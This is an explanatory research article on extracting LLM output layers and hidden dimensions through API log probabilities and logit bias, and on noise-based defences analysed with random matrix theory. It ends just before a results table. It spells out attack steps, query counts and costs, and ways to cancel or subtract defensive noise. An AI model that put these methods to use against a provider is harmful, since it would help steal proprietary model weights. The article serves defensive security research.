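# Noise, Random Token Subsets and Privacy Budgets as Defences Against Extraction Through Log Probabilities

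## What do log probabilities reveal about a language model?

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary is the list of all the tokens it can produce, often tens of thousands. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling routine picks the next one, usually at random but favouring tokens with higher scores. Companies that sell access to their models generally keep the weights, the numbers set during training, on their own servers. Customers send a prompt through an application programming interface (API) and receive the model's continuation.

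Some APIs return log probabilities with their text, which show how much probability the model gave to the chosen token and to a few alternatives. When Google added the feature to its Vertex AI platform, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented it to developers as a way to see why a model had picked one word over another. Log probabilities also reveal information about the model itself. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) showed at about the same time that an ordinary customer could use them to estimate the internal width of a commercial model. Carlini and colleagues also recovered the entire last layer of two OpenAI models. Using API answers to recover parameters, behaviour, prompts or data that the provider has not made public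 is called extraction.

### Logits, log probabilities and logit bias

Suppose a model has only three tokens in its vocabulary, Paris, Lyon and Rome, and the prompt is "The largest city in France is". The raw scores it gives the three tokens are its logits; let them be 2, 1 and 0. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

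p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + exp(z(3))]

The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probability of Paris is 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. A log probability (logprob) is the natural logarithm of such a probability. The right-hand columns below show the results after a user adds 3 to the logit of Rome.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Logit with +3 on Rome | Logprob with +3 on Rome |
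|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 0.67 | −0.41 | 2 | −1.41 |
| Lyon | 1 | 0.24 | −1.41 | 1 | −2.41 |
| Rome | 0 | 0.09 | −2.41 | 3 | −0.41 |

Every logprob in the fourth column is the token's logit minus 2.41, the logarithm of the total. Logprobs therefore preserve the differences between logits exactly and lose only one constant, which is the same for all tokens at that step.

An API with a top-K setting returns logprobs only for the K most likely tokens. With K = 2, a user of the toy model would see Paris and Lyon but not Rome. The 3 added to Rome's logit is a logit bias, a number the user may add to chosen tokens' logits before the softmax, usually to ban or favour particular words. OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, lists biases from −100 to 100 and a K of up to 20, with the caveat that support differs between models.

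Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 API providers, returned between 5 and 20 logprobs. Availability changes with model generations. On Google's developer forum, a reply to J_Kvt's question *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* confirms that the Gemini 3 series no longer returns logprobs.

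### Why the scores expose the last layer

Before it produces any logits, a model condenses the whole prompt into a list of h numbers, its hidden state. The length h is the hidden dimension, which people also call the width of the model. The output layer then multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W with V rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and h columns:

z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the hidden state and z is the vector of V logits. In most models V is much larger than the hidden dimension h. Carlini and colleagues give the example of the LLaMA family, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192.

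Because of this gap, the logits cannot vary freely. Suppose the toy model has a hidden dimension of 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0) for Paris, (0, 1) for Lyon and (1, −2) for Rome. The hidden state (2, 1) produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the table, and the hidden state (0, 3) produces 0, 3 and −6. Whatever the prompt, Rome's logit equals Paris's logit minus twice Lyon's, so all possible outputs lie on one flat plane inside three-dimensional space. In a real model, the outputs lie in an h-dimensional subspace of a V-dimensional space. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck, or the low-rank property. Finlayson and colleagues prove that it also holds for logprobs after the average over the whole vocabulary is subtracted from each one. The subtraction cancels the unknown constant, and the results still fill a space of at most h dimensions. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure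 of Language Models* (2025) starts from the same constraint and finds low-rank structure in logits over whole sequences of tokens as well.

An outsider can count the dimensions of that subspace without seeing W. In the procedure Carlini and colleagues describe, the outsider first sends n different prompts, with n larger than h, and stacks the n logit vectors as the columns of a matrix Q. Since every column is W times some hidden state, Q = W · H, where H holds the n hidden states. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, and the rank of this product cannot exceed h. It equals h provided W and H both have rank h, which held for all the larger models Carlini and colleagues tried. Once the outsider has collected h independent responses, every further response is a weighted sum of those.

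In practice, computers round their numbers, and the rounding errors make every response look slightly independent of the rest. The attacker handles this with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions and assigns each a size, its singular value. The true directions have large singular values and the rounding errors have tiny ones, so the attacker sorts the values and looks for the largest ratio between neighbouring values. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with h = 2,048, a sharp drop appears almost exactly at the 2,048th value once the number of prompts exceeds 2,048. With fewer prompts, there is no such drop. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model with h = 64 in which the singular values fall by fourteen orders of magnitude at position 64.

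The method of Carlini and colleagues came within 1 of the true width for five of six open models, which ranged from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA 65B. For GPT-2 Small, it returned 757 instead of 768 because the model's hidden states occupy only 757 directions at its default precision.

The decomposition also gives the attacker W up to a change of basis. It writes Q as U · Σ · Vᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and the product U · Σ equals W · G for some unknown h-by-h matrix G. Some of this ambiguity is permanent, because rotating every hidden state and applying the opposite rotation to W leaves all the logits unchanged, so no number of queries can distinguish the two versions. The rest can be removed because modern models rescale each hidden state to a fixed length just before the output layer. The hidden states then lie on a sphere and the logits on an ellipsoid, and fitting the ellipsoid determines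 W up to a rotation. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on a 14-million-parameter model, but it requires solving for a number of unknowns that grows with the square of h, which is prohibitive at production size.

### The 2024 extractions

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned full logit vectors, so they used logit bias to rebuild the vectors from top-5 lists. Each query added a large bias to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five beside the token that was already the most likely. They then took the difference between each biased token's logprob and that of this reference token, and subtracted the bias to get the token's logit relative to the reference. In the table above, for example, Rome is 1 ahead of Paris with a bias of 3, so it is 2 behind without the bias.

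At four logits per query, collecting a full vector for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries, and the attack needs more than h such vectors. Finding h alone takes fewer queries, because the logits for any subset of slightly more than h tokens are enough. With OpenAI's permission, the team ran the attack on five models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Queries and cost to find h | Queries and cost to recover W | Error in W |
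|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million, $1 | under 20 million, $4 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million, $2 | under 40 million, $12 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million, $2 | estimate only: $12 | |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million, $200 | estimate only: under 400 million, $2,000 | |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million, $800 | estimate only: under 400 million, $8,000 | |

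The error is the root-mean-square difference between the recovered and true weights after the best alignment of coordinates. For comparison, a randomly initialised matrix was off by about 2 × 10⁻² in tests on open models. OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct, which is unusually solid evidence for an attack on a closed system. OpenAI asked the team not to publish the figures for the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. The team did not recover W for these models or for babbage-002, so the much-quoted $2,000 is a projection from the smaller models.

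Finlayson and colleagues published a less certain estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a later version of the model (0125), at a cost they put under $1,000. OpenAI's API could return one of several slightly different answers to the same query, so they used one more slot in each top-5 list for a second unbiased token, whose distance from the first showed which variant had answered. The singular values of the collected outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, which suggested a hidden dimension of about that size. Because designers usually choose powers of two, Finlayson and colleagues guessed 4,096. They argued that the raw figure was probably too high, since each faulty response adds a spurious direction and none can remove one. About 500 corrupted outputs would account for the difference. That is plausible,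 but 4,096 remains a guess. So does their estimate of around 7 billion active parameters, which they based on what other models of that width look like. The guess about width could be checked, at least for an earlier version, against the figure that OpenAI confirmed to Carlini's team, but that figure is still unpublished.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the output layer, which is a small part of the whole model. They worried more about what extensions of the attack might recover. Khilar gives a reason to doubt that the same method will recover deeper layers. In one toy network, 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom in a weight matrix just beneath the output layer had no effect on any output, so an outsider could not recover them from the logits with any number of queries.

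OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the disclosure, and the cheap version of the attack no longer works on them. However, logprobs can still reveal a model's hidden dimension. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated this dimension for 32 open models using only the logprob of each sampled token, with no logit bias or top-K list. Their average error was 23%. For estimates within 30% of the true dimension, they used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack would have needed.

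### Three things an extractor may want

The output layer is only the first target. Extracting it requires log probabilities from thousands of prompts, and these must be precise because the attack depends on distinguishing true directions from small errors.

A second target is the model's behaviour. The extractor trains a surrogate, a separate model that imitates the original's answers, without trying to recover the original's weights. Scores help because they contain more information than the top token alone. In the toy example, the answer contains only "Paris", while the probabilities also show that Lyon ranked above Rome. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, knowledge distillation, in which the extractor collects prompts with their score vectors and adjusts the surrogate until its probabilities match. Training on full score vectors takes far fewer examples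 than training on answers alone. Because the surrogate learns from many different prompts, an error in any single score also matters less than it would in reconstructing W.

The third target is the hidden prompts and private data that went into the model. Many applications place instructions before the user's text, and those instructions influence the probability of every token that follows. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a method for recovering the hidden text from logprobs, which uses the low-rank property to compress a full set of scores. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), simple classifiers given only the top 20 logits recovered many attributes of the input at better than chance, even when trained on as few as 100 examples.

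*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) instead divides attacks into those on functionality, training data and prompts, with no separate heading for the output layer. The output layer should be treated separately when judging defences, because it is the target with the clearest mathematics. Extracting it also reduces the number of API calls needed to extract the other two. Once an extractor knows the subspace in which all outputs lie, about h logits determine the rest. For a model with 100,000 tokens and h = 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues calculate that a full vector then takes about 800 API calls instead of 20,000 or more.

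### Where a provider can put the noise

One obvious defence is to add noise to the logprobs deliberately. They already vary slightly because identical requests run on different hardware and alongside different traffic. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks and saw each logprob drift around an average. The point at which a defence adds noise matters a great deal.

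Report-only noise changes the logprobs that the customer sees, but not the scores that the system uses to sample text. In the toy example, the API might report −0.6 for Paris instead of −0.41, but Paris would still come up 67% of the time. The quality of the text stays the same, but the reported numbers become less accurate for anyone who relies on them. Because the text still follows the true probabilities, an outsider can still estimate them by repeating a prompt many times and counting the results.

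Decoding noise is added to the logits before sampling, so it can change the text as well. Suppose the system always picks the top-scoring token, and the provider adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each logit. According to a formula in Wang and colleagues, two logits a distance Δ apart stay in order with probability Φ(Δ / (√2 σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the logit for Paris is 1 higher than the logit for Lyon, the two change order about 8% of the time with σ = 0.5 and about 24% with σ = 1. The benefit is that counting output tokens no longer directly reveals the original probabilities, because the tokens are chosen from the altered scores.

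Published proposals are not always labelled as decoding noise or report-only noise. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) uses decoding noise, because the model picks its next token from the perturbed logits. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) also tests decoding noise. In one experiment, a model with access to a secret four-digit PIN generated numbers for an unrelated task, and those numbers revealed the PIN. The experiment added Gaussian noise to the 22 logits for numeric tokens during generation and measured the damage through perplexity, a standard gauge of how well a model predicts ordinary text. Noise on those 22 logits raised perplexity less than noise on the whole vocabulary. Report-only noise would not have protected the PIN, because the leak was in the generated text.

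For some services, the distinction between changing the reported scores and changing the answer hardly matters. If an API returns only scores and the customer's software picks the option with the highest score, noise in the scores can change the answer too.

The defences that randomise an API's answers fall into three families. Noise defences add random amounts to the scores. The noise is either drawn afresh for every query or fixed by a secret key, so that the same prompt (prompt-fixed noise) or the same account (user-fixed noise) always gets the same noise. Random token subsets return accurate logprobs, but only for randomly chosen tokens. Privacy budgets come from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much any set of answers can disclose. Each answered query uses up part of a fixed allowance, usually written ε. When the allowance is gone, the API either stops answering or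 returns only answers that don't depend on the protected secret.

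## How much noise would hide the output layer, in theory?

The simplest noise defence adds an independent Gaussian random number, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to every logit. Suppose an attacker collects full logit vectors for N different prompts and stacks them as columns, as in the 2024 attack. Without noise the result is Q = W · H, a matrix of rank h. With noise it is

Y = Q + E

where E is a V-by-N matrix of random numbers. Each noisy column now points in a direction of its own, so Y has full rank and counting independent columns no longer works. What can survive is the drop in the singular values after position h. Random matrix theory, which studies the singular values and eigenvalues of large random arrays, predicts how much noise it takes to fill in that drop.

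### How far noise can move a singular value

Weyl's inequality, which dates from 1912, caps the damage. For every position i,

|s(i, Q + E) − s(i, Q)| ≤ ‖E‖

where s(i, ·) is the i-th largest singular value of a matrix and ‖E‖, the operator norm, is the largest singular value of the noise alone. Q has h positive singular values, followed by zeros. After the noise, the value at position h + 1 is therefore at most ‖E‖, and the value at position h is at least s(h, Q) − ‖E‖. If the weakest true singular value is more than twice ‖E‖, some gap at position h is certain.

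The norm of Gaussian noise is easy to predict. For a V-by-N matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries, *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) shows that the largest singular value exceeds √N + √V + t with probability at most 2·exp(−t²/2). Multiplying by the noise level σ gives ‖E‖ ≈ σ(√N + √V).

Boyle and colleagues used 10,000 prompts in their experiments on the open model Mistral-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. For a noise matrix of that size with σ = 1, the norm is about 100 + 179 = 279. It varies little. With t = 5, the chance of a norm above 284 is less than 1 in 100,000. Weyl's inequality then guarantees a gap only if the weakest true singular value is above 558. Boyle and colleagues also conclude in general that the inequality by itself guarantees an attacker little when the matrix is large.

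However, an attack can still succeed without a guarantee. The inequality allows for the worst possible noise, which lines up with the signal and cancels it. Independent random noise hardly ever does that because it spreads over thousands of directions.

The difference becomes plain when the attacker sends more prompts. Let λ be the variance of the logits, from prompt to prompt, along the weakest of the h signal directions. The weakest singular value of Q is then about √(Nλ), and the Weyl guarantee requires

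√(Nλ) > 2σ(√N + √V)

If λ is 4σ² or less, no value of N satisfies this. An attacker facing λ = σ² would therefore never get a guarantee, but the next steps show that the attacker can still succeed.

When λ = σ² = 1, a direction spread evenly over 32,000 tokens moves each token's logit by only about 0.006, and the noise on each token is 179 times larger. This makes the case harder for the attacker than the equal variances may suggest. The attacker can still find the direction because it moves all the logits in a fixed pattern, while the noise is independent across tokens.

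### Why more prompts help the attacker

The covariance matrix of the logits shows how the logits of each pair of tokens vary together across prompts. Its eigenvalues are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. Without noise, h eigenvalues are positive, the smallest of which is λ, and the other V − h are zero. Adding independent noise with variance σ² to each token's logit raises every eigenvalue by σ², so the first h are at least λ + σ² and the rest are σ².

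*Sample eigenvalue based detection of high-dimensional signals in white noise* (Nadakuditi and Edelman, 2007) starts from the same decomposition. In radar and sonar, an engineer wants to know how many sources are reaching an array of sensors. If the engineer knew the true covariance matrix, they could count the eigenvalues that tie for the smallest and subtract that count from the number of sensors. This works for any σ, even if the engineer doesn't know it. Adding independent noise of equal variance to the logits therefore can't hide h from someone with unlimited prompts.

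With a limited number of prompts, the attacker has to estimate the covariance from N samples. The eigenvalues that should equal σ² then spread out, and the largest is close to σ²(1 + √(V/N))², which is 4σ² at N = V and 1.21σ² at N = 100V. More prompts narrow this spread until the signal eigenvalues lie above it.

This argument doesn't require the attacker to repeat a prompt, so it applies to prompt-fixed noise as well as fresh noise. Boyle and colleagues generate their prompt-fixed noise with a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs on different inputs look like independent random draws to anyone without the key. Across N different prompts, the noise therefore looks independent to the attacker, as before. Fixing the noise stops an attacker from averaging it out by repeating one prompt, but it doesn't change the number of different prompts needed. Noise that depended only on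 the account would be much weaker, because adding the same vector to every column raises the rank by at most one.

### How many prompts it takes

A signal eigenvalue separates from the noise only above a sharp threshold, known as the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005), they considered data in which all but a few of the true eigenvalues equal 1. They proved that the largest eigenvalue of the sample separates from the rest only if some true eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √(variables/samples).

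Their paper is not about language models, so the step to logits is a derivation from the theorem. Take the V tokens as the variables and the N prompts as the samples, and divide every eigenvalue by σ². The weakest signal direction becomes visible when

(λ + σ²)/σ² > 1 + √(V/N)

which rearranges to

N > V(σ²/λ)²

With V = 32,000 and λ = σ², the attacker needs about 32,000 prompts. Doubling σ makes σ²/λ four times larger. The number of prompts grows with the square of that ratio, so the attacker then needs 16 times as many, or about 512,000.

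Baik and colleagues proved their result for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured that real data have the same threshold. Logits are real numbers and aren't Gaussian. Bloemendal and Virág (2010), in *Limits of spiked random matrices I*, proved the conjecture for real data with one signal direction. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, come closer to what an extractor does. They work directly with singular values and allow several signal directions and tall or wide matrices. When the noise is Gaussian, their signal can be any fixed low-rank matrix. Their threshold agrees with the one above.

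For 10,000 prompts and σ = 1, the threshold is a singular value of about 134, less than a quarter of the 558 that Weyl's inequality required. It is also lower than the noise norm of 279, because the attacker sees the signal and noise added together, and the sum can have a singular value above the noise norm even when the signal alone does not.

The table applies the formulas of Baik and colleagues and of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi to one direction with λ = σ² in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Eigenvalues are in units of σ². The last column is the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions, which ranges from 0 for a useless estimate to 1 for a perfect one.

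| Prompts | Largest noise eigenvalue | Weakest signal eigenvalue | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.78 | hidden in the noise | 0 |
| 32,000 | 4.00 | at the threshold | 0 |
| 128,000 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 0.60 |
| 320,000 | 1.73 | 2.20 | 0.82 |
| 3,200,000 | 1.21 | 2.02 | 0.98 |

An attack that fails with 10,000 prompts may therefore work with 100,000, and a test at a single value of N can't rule that out.

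Without noise, slightly more than 4,096 prompts would reveal a hidden dimension of 4,096, so 32,000 looks like only an eightfold increase. The true cost is higher, because noise also takes away the shortcut of reading only slightly more than h tokens per prompt. When logits are noisy, reading fewer tokens also captures less of the signal. If the weakest direction is spread evenly over the vocabulary, keeping only V′ tokens shrinks λ by the factor V′/V. Putting this into the threshold gives

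N · V′ > (Vσ²/λ)²

The left side is the total number of noisy logits, and the right side doesn't depend on V′. For λ = σ², the total is about 1 billion, compared with about 17 million exact logits in the attack without noise. This noise multiplies the number of logits the attacker needs by about 61. Doubling σ raises the multiple to nearly 1,000, because the total grows with the fourth power of σ. This growth helps a provider if its users can tolerate the extra noise.

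Near the threshold, the attacker also needs a better way to estimate the count than the largest-ratio rule of Carlini and colleagues. In the 128,000-prompt row of the table, the ratio between neighbouring singular values at the true position is only about 1.05, and ordinary differences between strong signals could easily exceed that. Nadakuditi and Edelman offer an estimator that doesn't require σ. For each candidate count, it treats the leftover eigenvalues as noise and checks whether they are as spread out as pure noise would be for that number of variables and samples. It also penalises high counts.

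With too few samples, this estimator undercounts the signals, and Nadakuditi and Edelman argue that any method based on the sample eigenvalues alone must do the same. An attacker with too few prompts would therefore underestimate the model's width, and the estimate would grow as they added prompts. Nadakuditi and Edelman add that methods which exploit known structure in the eigenvectors might find weaker signals. An attacker who already knew something about W, perhaps from a related open model, might therefore need fewer prompts than the formula gives. The threshold measures how many prompts one family of attacks needs and doesn't prove that the output layer is secure.

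### Finding h and recovering W

Just past the threshold, an attacker can tell that a direction exists but has almost no idea where it points. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give the squared cosine for a single signal direction. With c = V/N and r = λ/σ², it is

1 − c(1 + r) / [r(r + c)]

For r = 1 this simplifies to (1 − c)/(1 + c), the formula used for the last column of the table. At 128,000 prompts, four times the threshold, the estimated direction is still about 39 degrees off. Reaching a squared cosine of 0.99 takes about 6.4 million prompts, 200 times the threshold. Beyond that, the error in the angle shrinks as 1/√N, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many prompts.

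Recovering W accurately therefore needs far more data than finding the width h. Khilar saw the same difference in a toy model, where h was still recovered correctly with noise of σ = 1, while the error in W grew in proportion to σ. A provider that mainly wants to protect the weights needs less noise than one that wants to keep h secret.

Noise protects the weak directions of the output layer better than the strong ones, though. At 32,000 prompts, a direction with λ = 100σ² already reaches a squared cosine of 0.99, while one with λ = σ² is only just becoming detectable. The attacker would recover the strongest directions early and accurately, but would recover the weak ones much later, if at all.

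### Where the estimate breaks down

The threshold theorems assume that signal directions are few compared with the size of the matrix. Mistral-7B has 4,096 of them in a space of 32,000 dimensions, or 13%. *Mesoscopic Rectangular Spikes under Subspace Local Laws* (Shmalo, 2026) extends the theory to a number of directions that grows with the matrix, as long as it becomes a vanishing fraction of the dimension. When the fraction stays fixed, the signal changes the distribution of the bulk of the singular values, and the simple formula is no longer exact. The figure of 32,000 prompts is therefore best read as an order of magnitude.

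λ itself is a bigger uncertainty. A provider can measure it by decomposing its own noise-free logits, but an outsider can't know it in advance, and it may be tiny, as it is for the 11 nearly unused directions of GPT-2 Small. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* reports that the singular values of a logit matrix from the open model OLMo-7b fall off as a power law with an exponent of about 0.536. That matrix covers continuations several tokens long, so it is only weak evidence about next-token logits. If the singular values of next-token logits decayed in the same way, the 4,096th direction would have roughly 1/7,500 of the variance of the first, and exposing twice as many directions would take about 4.4 times as many prompts. The attacker's count of directions would rise slowly as they added prompts, with no clear drop in the singular values to show that the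 count was complete.

That makes the exact width hard to find, but the attacker may not need every direction. An attacker who had found 3,900 directions could reasonably round up to 4,096, the nearest power of two.

The argument also applies to noise that isn't Gaussian. Boyle and colleagues also study a defence that adds a fixed amount to the logits of a random share of the tokens. Adding 2 to a random half of them raises the logits by 1 on average, and this shift cancels in the logprobs. The remaining noise has a variance of 1, so by this estimate it should protect about as well as Gaussian noise with σ = 1.

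If some tokens get more noise than others, the smallest eigenvalues are no longer equal, and a very noisy token can look like a signal direction. The covariance argument then fails, but Weyl's inequality still holds because it makes no assumption about the noise.

An attacker could measure the noise and correct for it. *Fundamental limit of sample generalized eigenvalue based detection of signals in noise* (2009) analyses detection when the noise covariance is estimated from samples that contain no signal. The fewer such samples there are, the stronger a signal must be to be detected. An attacker could collect these samples if the noise were drawn afresh for each query, because the difference between two answers to the same prompt would be pure noise, but not if the noise were fixed for each prompt. *Spike Estimation from Heteroscedastic Noise via Random Splitting* (2026) describes a method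 for unequal noise that splits the data with a random mask and gives a consistent estimate of each signal's strength. However, it requires the number of signals as an input, and an attacker looking for h is trying to find that number.

Noise that depends on the model's internal state can help either the provider or the attacker. If the provider adds it to the hidden state before multiplying by W, every output stays in the original h-dimensional subspace and the width is as exposed as before. Carlini and colleagues suggest instead that the provider append extra columns to W and feed them random numbers. The logits then occupy more dimensions, and additional prompts only strengthen the evidence for the wrong width. Boyle and colleagues pass the logits through a curved function, softplus, before adding noise. The signal itself then no longer has rank h, so the formula can't give the number of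 prompts an attacker would need.

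## Which kinds of noise have held up against output-layer recovery in tests?

Few researchers have tested noise against output-layer recovery. Carlini and colleagues tried it briefly in 2024, and two studies from the summer of 2026, by Khilar and by Boyle and colleagues, went further. The results of the two later studies seem to conflict. In Khilar's toy model, the attacker still finds the hidden dimension when the noise is as large as the logits, but Boyle and colleagues concealed Mistral-7B's hidden dimension with noise whose standard deviation was only about 0.5.

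### Rounding, Gaussian noise and fake dimensions

Providers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. The rounding acts as a kind of noise, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether it hinders the attack. They ran Llama-7B with 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight and recovered the same hidden dimension from the same number of queries each time. This is expected because rounding the entries of W gives a slightly different matrix that still has h columns, so the logits still span at most h dimensions. Only rounding in the later arithmetic can add dimensions.

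They also simulated prompt-fixed Gaussian noise on GPT-2, ada and babbage by adding it to logits they had already collected, then extracted W again. For GPT-2, they compared the result with the true weights. For ada and babbage, they compared it with the W they had extracted without noise. They plotted the error against σ but did not identify a noise level that defeats the attack. They called these experiments preliminary.

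Their test of fake dimensions had a clearer outcome. They added 256 columns to the output layer of GPT-2 Small, at right angles to the real ones, and fed them Gaussian random numbers. The new columns were small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged but large enough to look real. The attack then estimated a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of about 768.

Adding fake dimensions hides the model's true width only if the random numbers stay the same whenever a prompt repeats. If they changed with each query, an attacker could send one prompt many times and subtract the answers from each other. The true logits would cancel, leaving differences that span exactly the 256 fake dimensions. The attacker could then subtract 256 from 1,024 to get the true width, 768. Fake dimensions also do little to protect W, because the space the attacker recovers still contains the real space.

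### A toy model that reveals its width at every noise level

Khilar added independent noise to the logits of a toy model with h = 64, whose logits have a typical size of about 1. The third column below gives the ratio between the 64th and 65th singular values, which the attacker uses to find h. The last column gives the error in W after the best rotation.

| Noise σ | Recovered h | Ratio at position 64 | Error in W |
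|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 64 | 24,800 | 0.000003 |
| 0.001 | 64 | 2,490 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 64 | 248 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 64 | 24.6 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 64 | 2.56 | 0.036 |

The ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/σ. If that trend continued, the ratio would approach 1 at a σ of about 2.5, but Khilar tested no σ above 1. The error in W grows in proportion to σ.

The error column describes a demanding form of the attack, which fits an ellipsoid to the logits to recover W up to a rotation. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) report in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that the computing time for this fit grows with the sixth power of h, and that at h = 4,096 it needs about 8.4 million full logit vectors. Even on small models, the standard fit sometimes failed because of a tiny constant that models add during normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. The constant pulls the outputs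 slightly inside the ellipsoid, and the fitted surface was then not always an ellipsoid, so Finlayson and colleagues had to use a fitting method that allows only ellipsoids.

This form of the attack is therefore impractical at production size, even without noise. Khilar's result for h matters more to a provider because counting dimensions doesn't require the ellipsoid.

### Noise that cannot hide the width

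Some changes to the logits fail as a defence however large they are. Adding the same list of offsets to every response raises the rank of the attacker's matrix by at most one. Multiplying a whole response by a random factor rescales one column of the matrix, and multiplying one token's logit by the same factor in every response rescales one row. Neither changes the rank unless a factor is zero. Using a separate random factor for every token in every response would raise the rank, but this is equivalent to adding noise whose size depends on the logit.

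Sorted noise preserves the ranking of the tokens, but an attacker can remove nearly all of it. The provider draws one random number per token, sorts them, and gives the largest to the top token, the next largest to the second, and so on, so the most likely token stays the same. The attacker can also see the ranking, and can use it to estimate the noise on each token. With 32,000 Gaussian draws, the number given to a token in the middle of the ranking is predictable to within about 0.007σ. The attacker then subtracts the expected value for each rank. If σ is unknown, they can try several values and keep the one that gives the sharpest drop in the singular values.

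The choice of seed for the noise also matters. Some text watermarks seed their changes with the last few tokens of the text. Boyle and colleagues point out that with such a seed, an attacker could get the same noise each time by ending every prompt with the same few tokens. They therefore seed the noise with the model's final hidden state and a secret key, using the keyed hash function BLAKE3. They mention a hash of the whole prompt as an alternative.

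The alternative may be safer in practice, because hidden states can vary slightly when the same prompt runs on different hardware. A hash function turns even a tiny change in its input into a completely different output, so a provider that hashes the raw hidden state might accidentally produce fresh noise when a prompt is repeated.

### What hid the width of Mistral-7B

Boyle and colleagues sent Mistral-7B 10,000 prompts, each made of two random tokens, and added noise to the full logit vectors. They computed the singular values and estimated h from the largest gap between consecutive ones. The attacker in this test saw every logit directly, which no known commercial API allows.

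In one series of tests, the noise was a fixed amount added to the scores of a random half of the tokens. The table gives the standard deviation of this noise, which is half the amount added.

| Amount added to half the tokens | Standard deviation | Singular values near position 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | sharp drop |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | sharp drop |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | a bend in the curve |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | nothing visible |
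| 2.0 | 1 | nothing visible |

Gaussian noise also weakened the attack gradually. The size of the noise mattered more than the share of tokens that received it, as expected, because the variance grows with the square of the size but only linearly with the share.

Boyle and colleagues also tried robust principal component analysis (robust PCA), which splits a matrix into a low-rank part and a part with few non-zero entries. It succeeded and failed in the same settings as the ordinary attack. Its failures are weak evidence for the defence, because robust PCA was poorly suited to the problem. In the experiments they cite, it handled errors in up to 10% of the entries, while most of their own settings disturbed 25% or 50%. The theorem they quote, with its unspecified constants set to 1, also covers only ranks up to about 93 for a matrix of this size, far below 4,096.

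### Softplus-then-perturb

Plain noise can change which token comes out on top. To avoid this, Boyle and colleagues designed a method called softplus-then-perturb, which has four steps:

1. The model computes its logits z as usual.
2. The provider draws a random factor α between 1 and 4 for the prompt and multiplies every logit by it.
3. The provider replaces each result x with softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ). Large positive values barely change, and negative ones end up just above zero.
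4. The provider adds noise seeded by the hidden state, and the model samples its next token from the result.

The third step keeps the tokens in the same order and raises the rank of the logits above h. By itself it gives no protection, because anyone can undo the softplus with the formula x = log(eʸ − 1). This recovers the original logits multiplied by α, which have the same rank as the originals.

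Inverting the softplus no longer works directly after noise is added, so Boyle and colleagues adapted the method. When the noise was a fixed positive amount, they shifted each response so that its mean matched the overall mean, replaced zero and negative values with a tiny positive number, and then inverted the softplus. With 1 added to half the tokens, the singular values dropped at around 3,600, which is 12% too low, but an attacker who assumed a power of two would still guess 4,096. When the fixed amount was negative, the lowest value in a response revealed it, so they could remove it from the affected entries before inverting. Gaussian noise has no single offset to remove, and it withstood every attack they tried.

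The next table shows how much the noise degrades the model's output for users. MMLU is a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Perplexity, computed with a larger model, Llama-3-8B, measures how unpredictable the generated text is, and lower is better. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved from the original ones, with 0 meaning no change. Top-50 agreement is the share of the original 50 most likely tokens that stay in the top 50.

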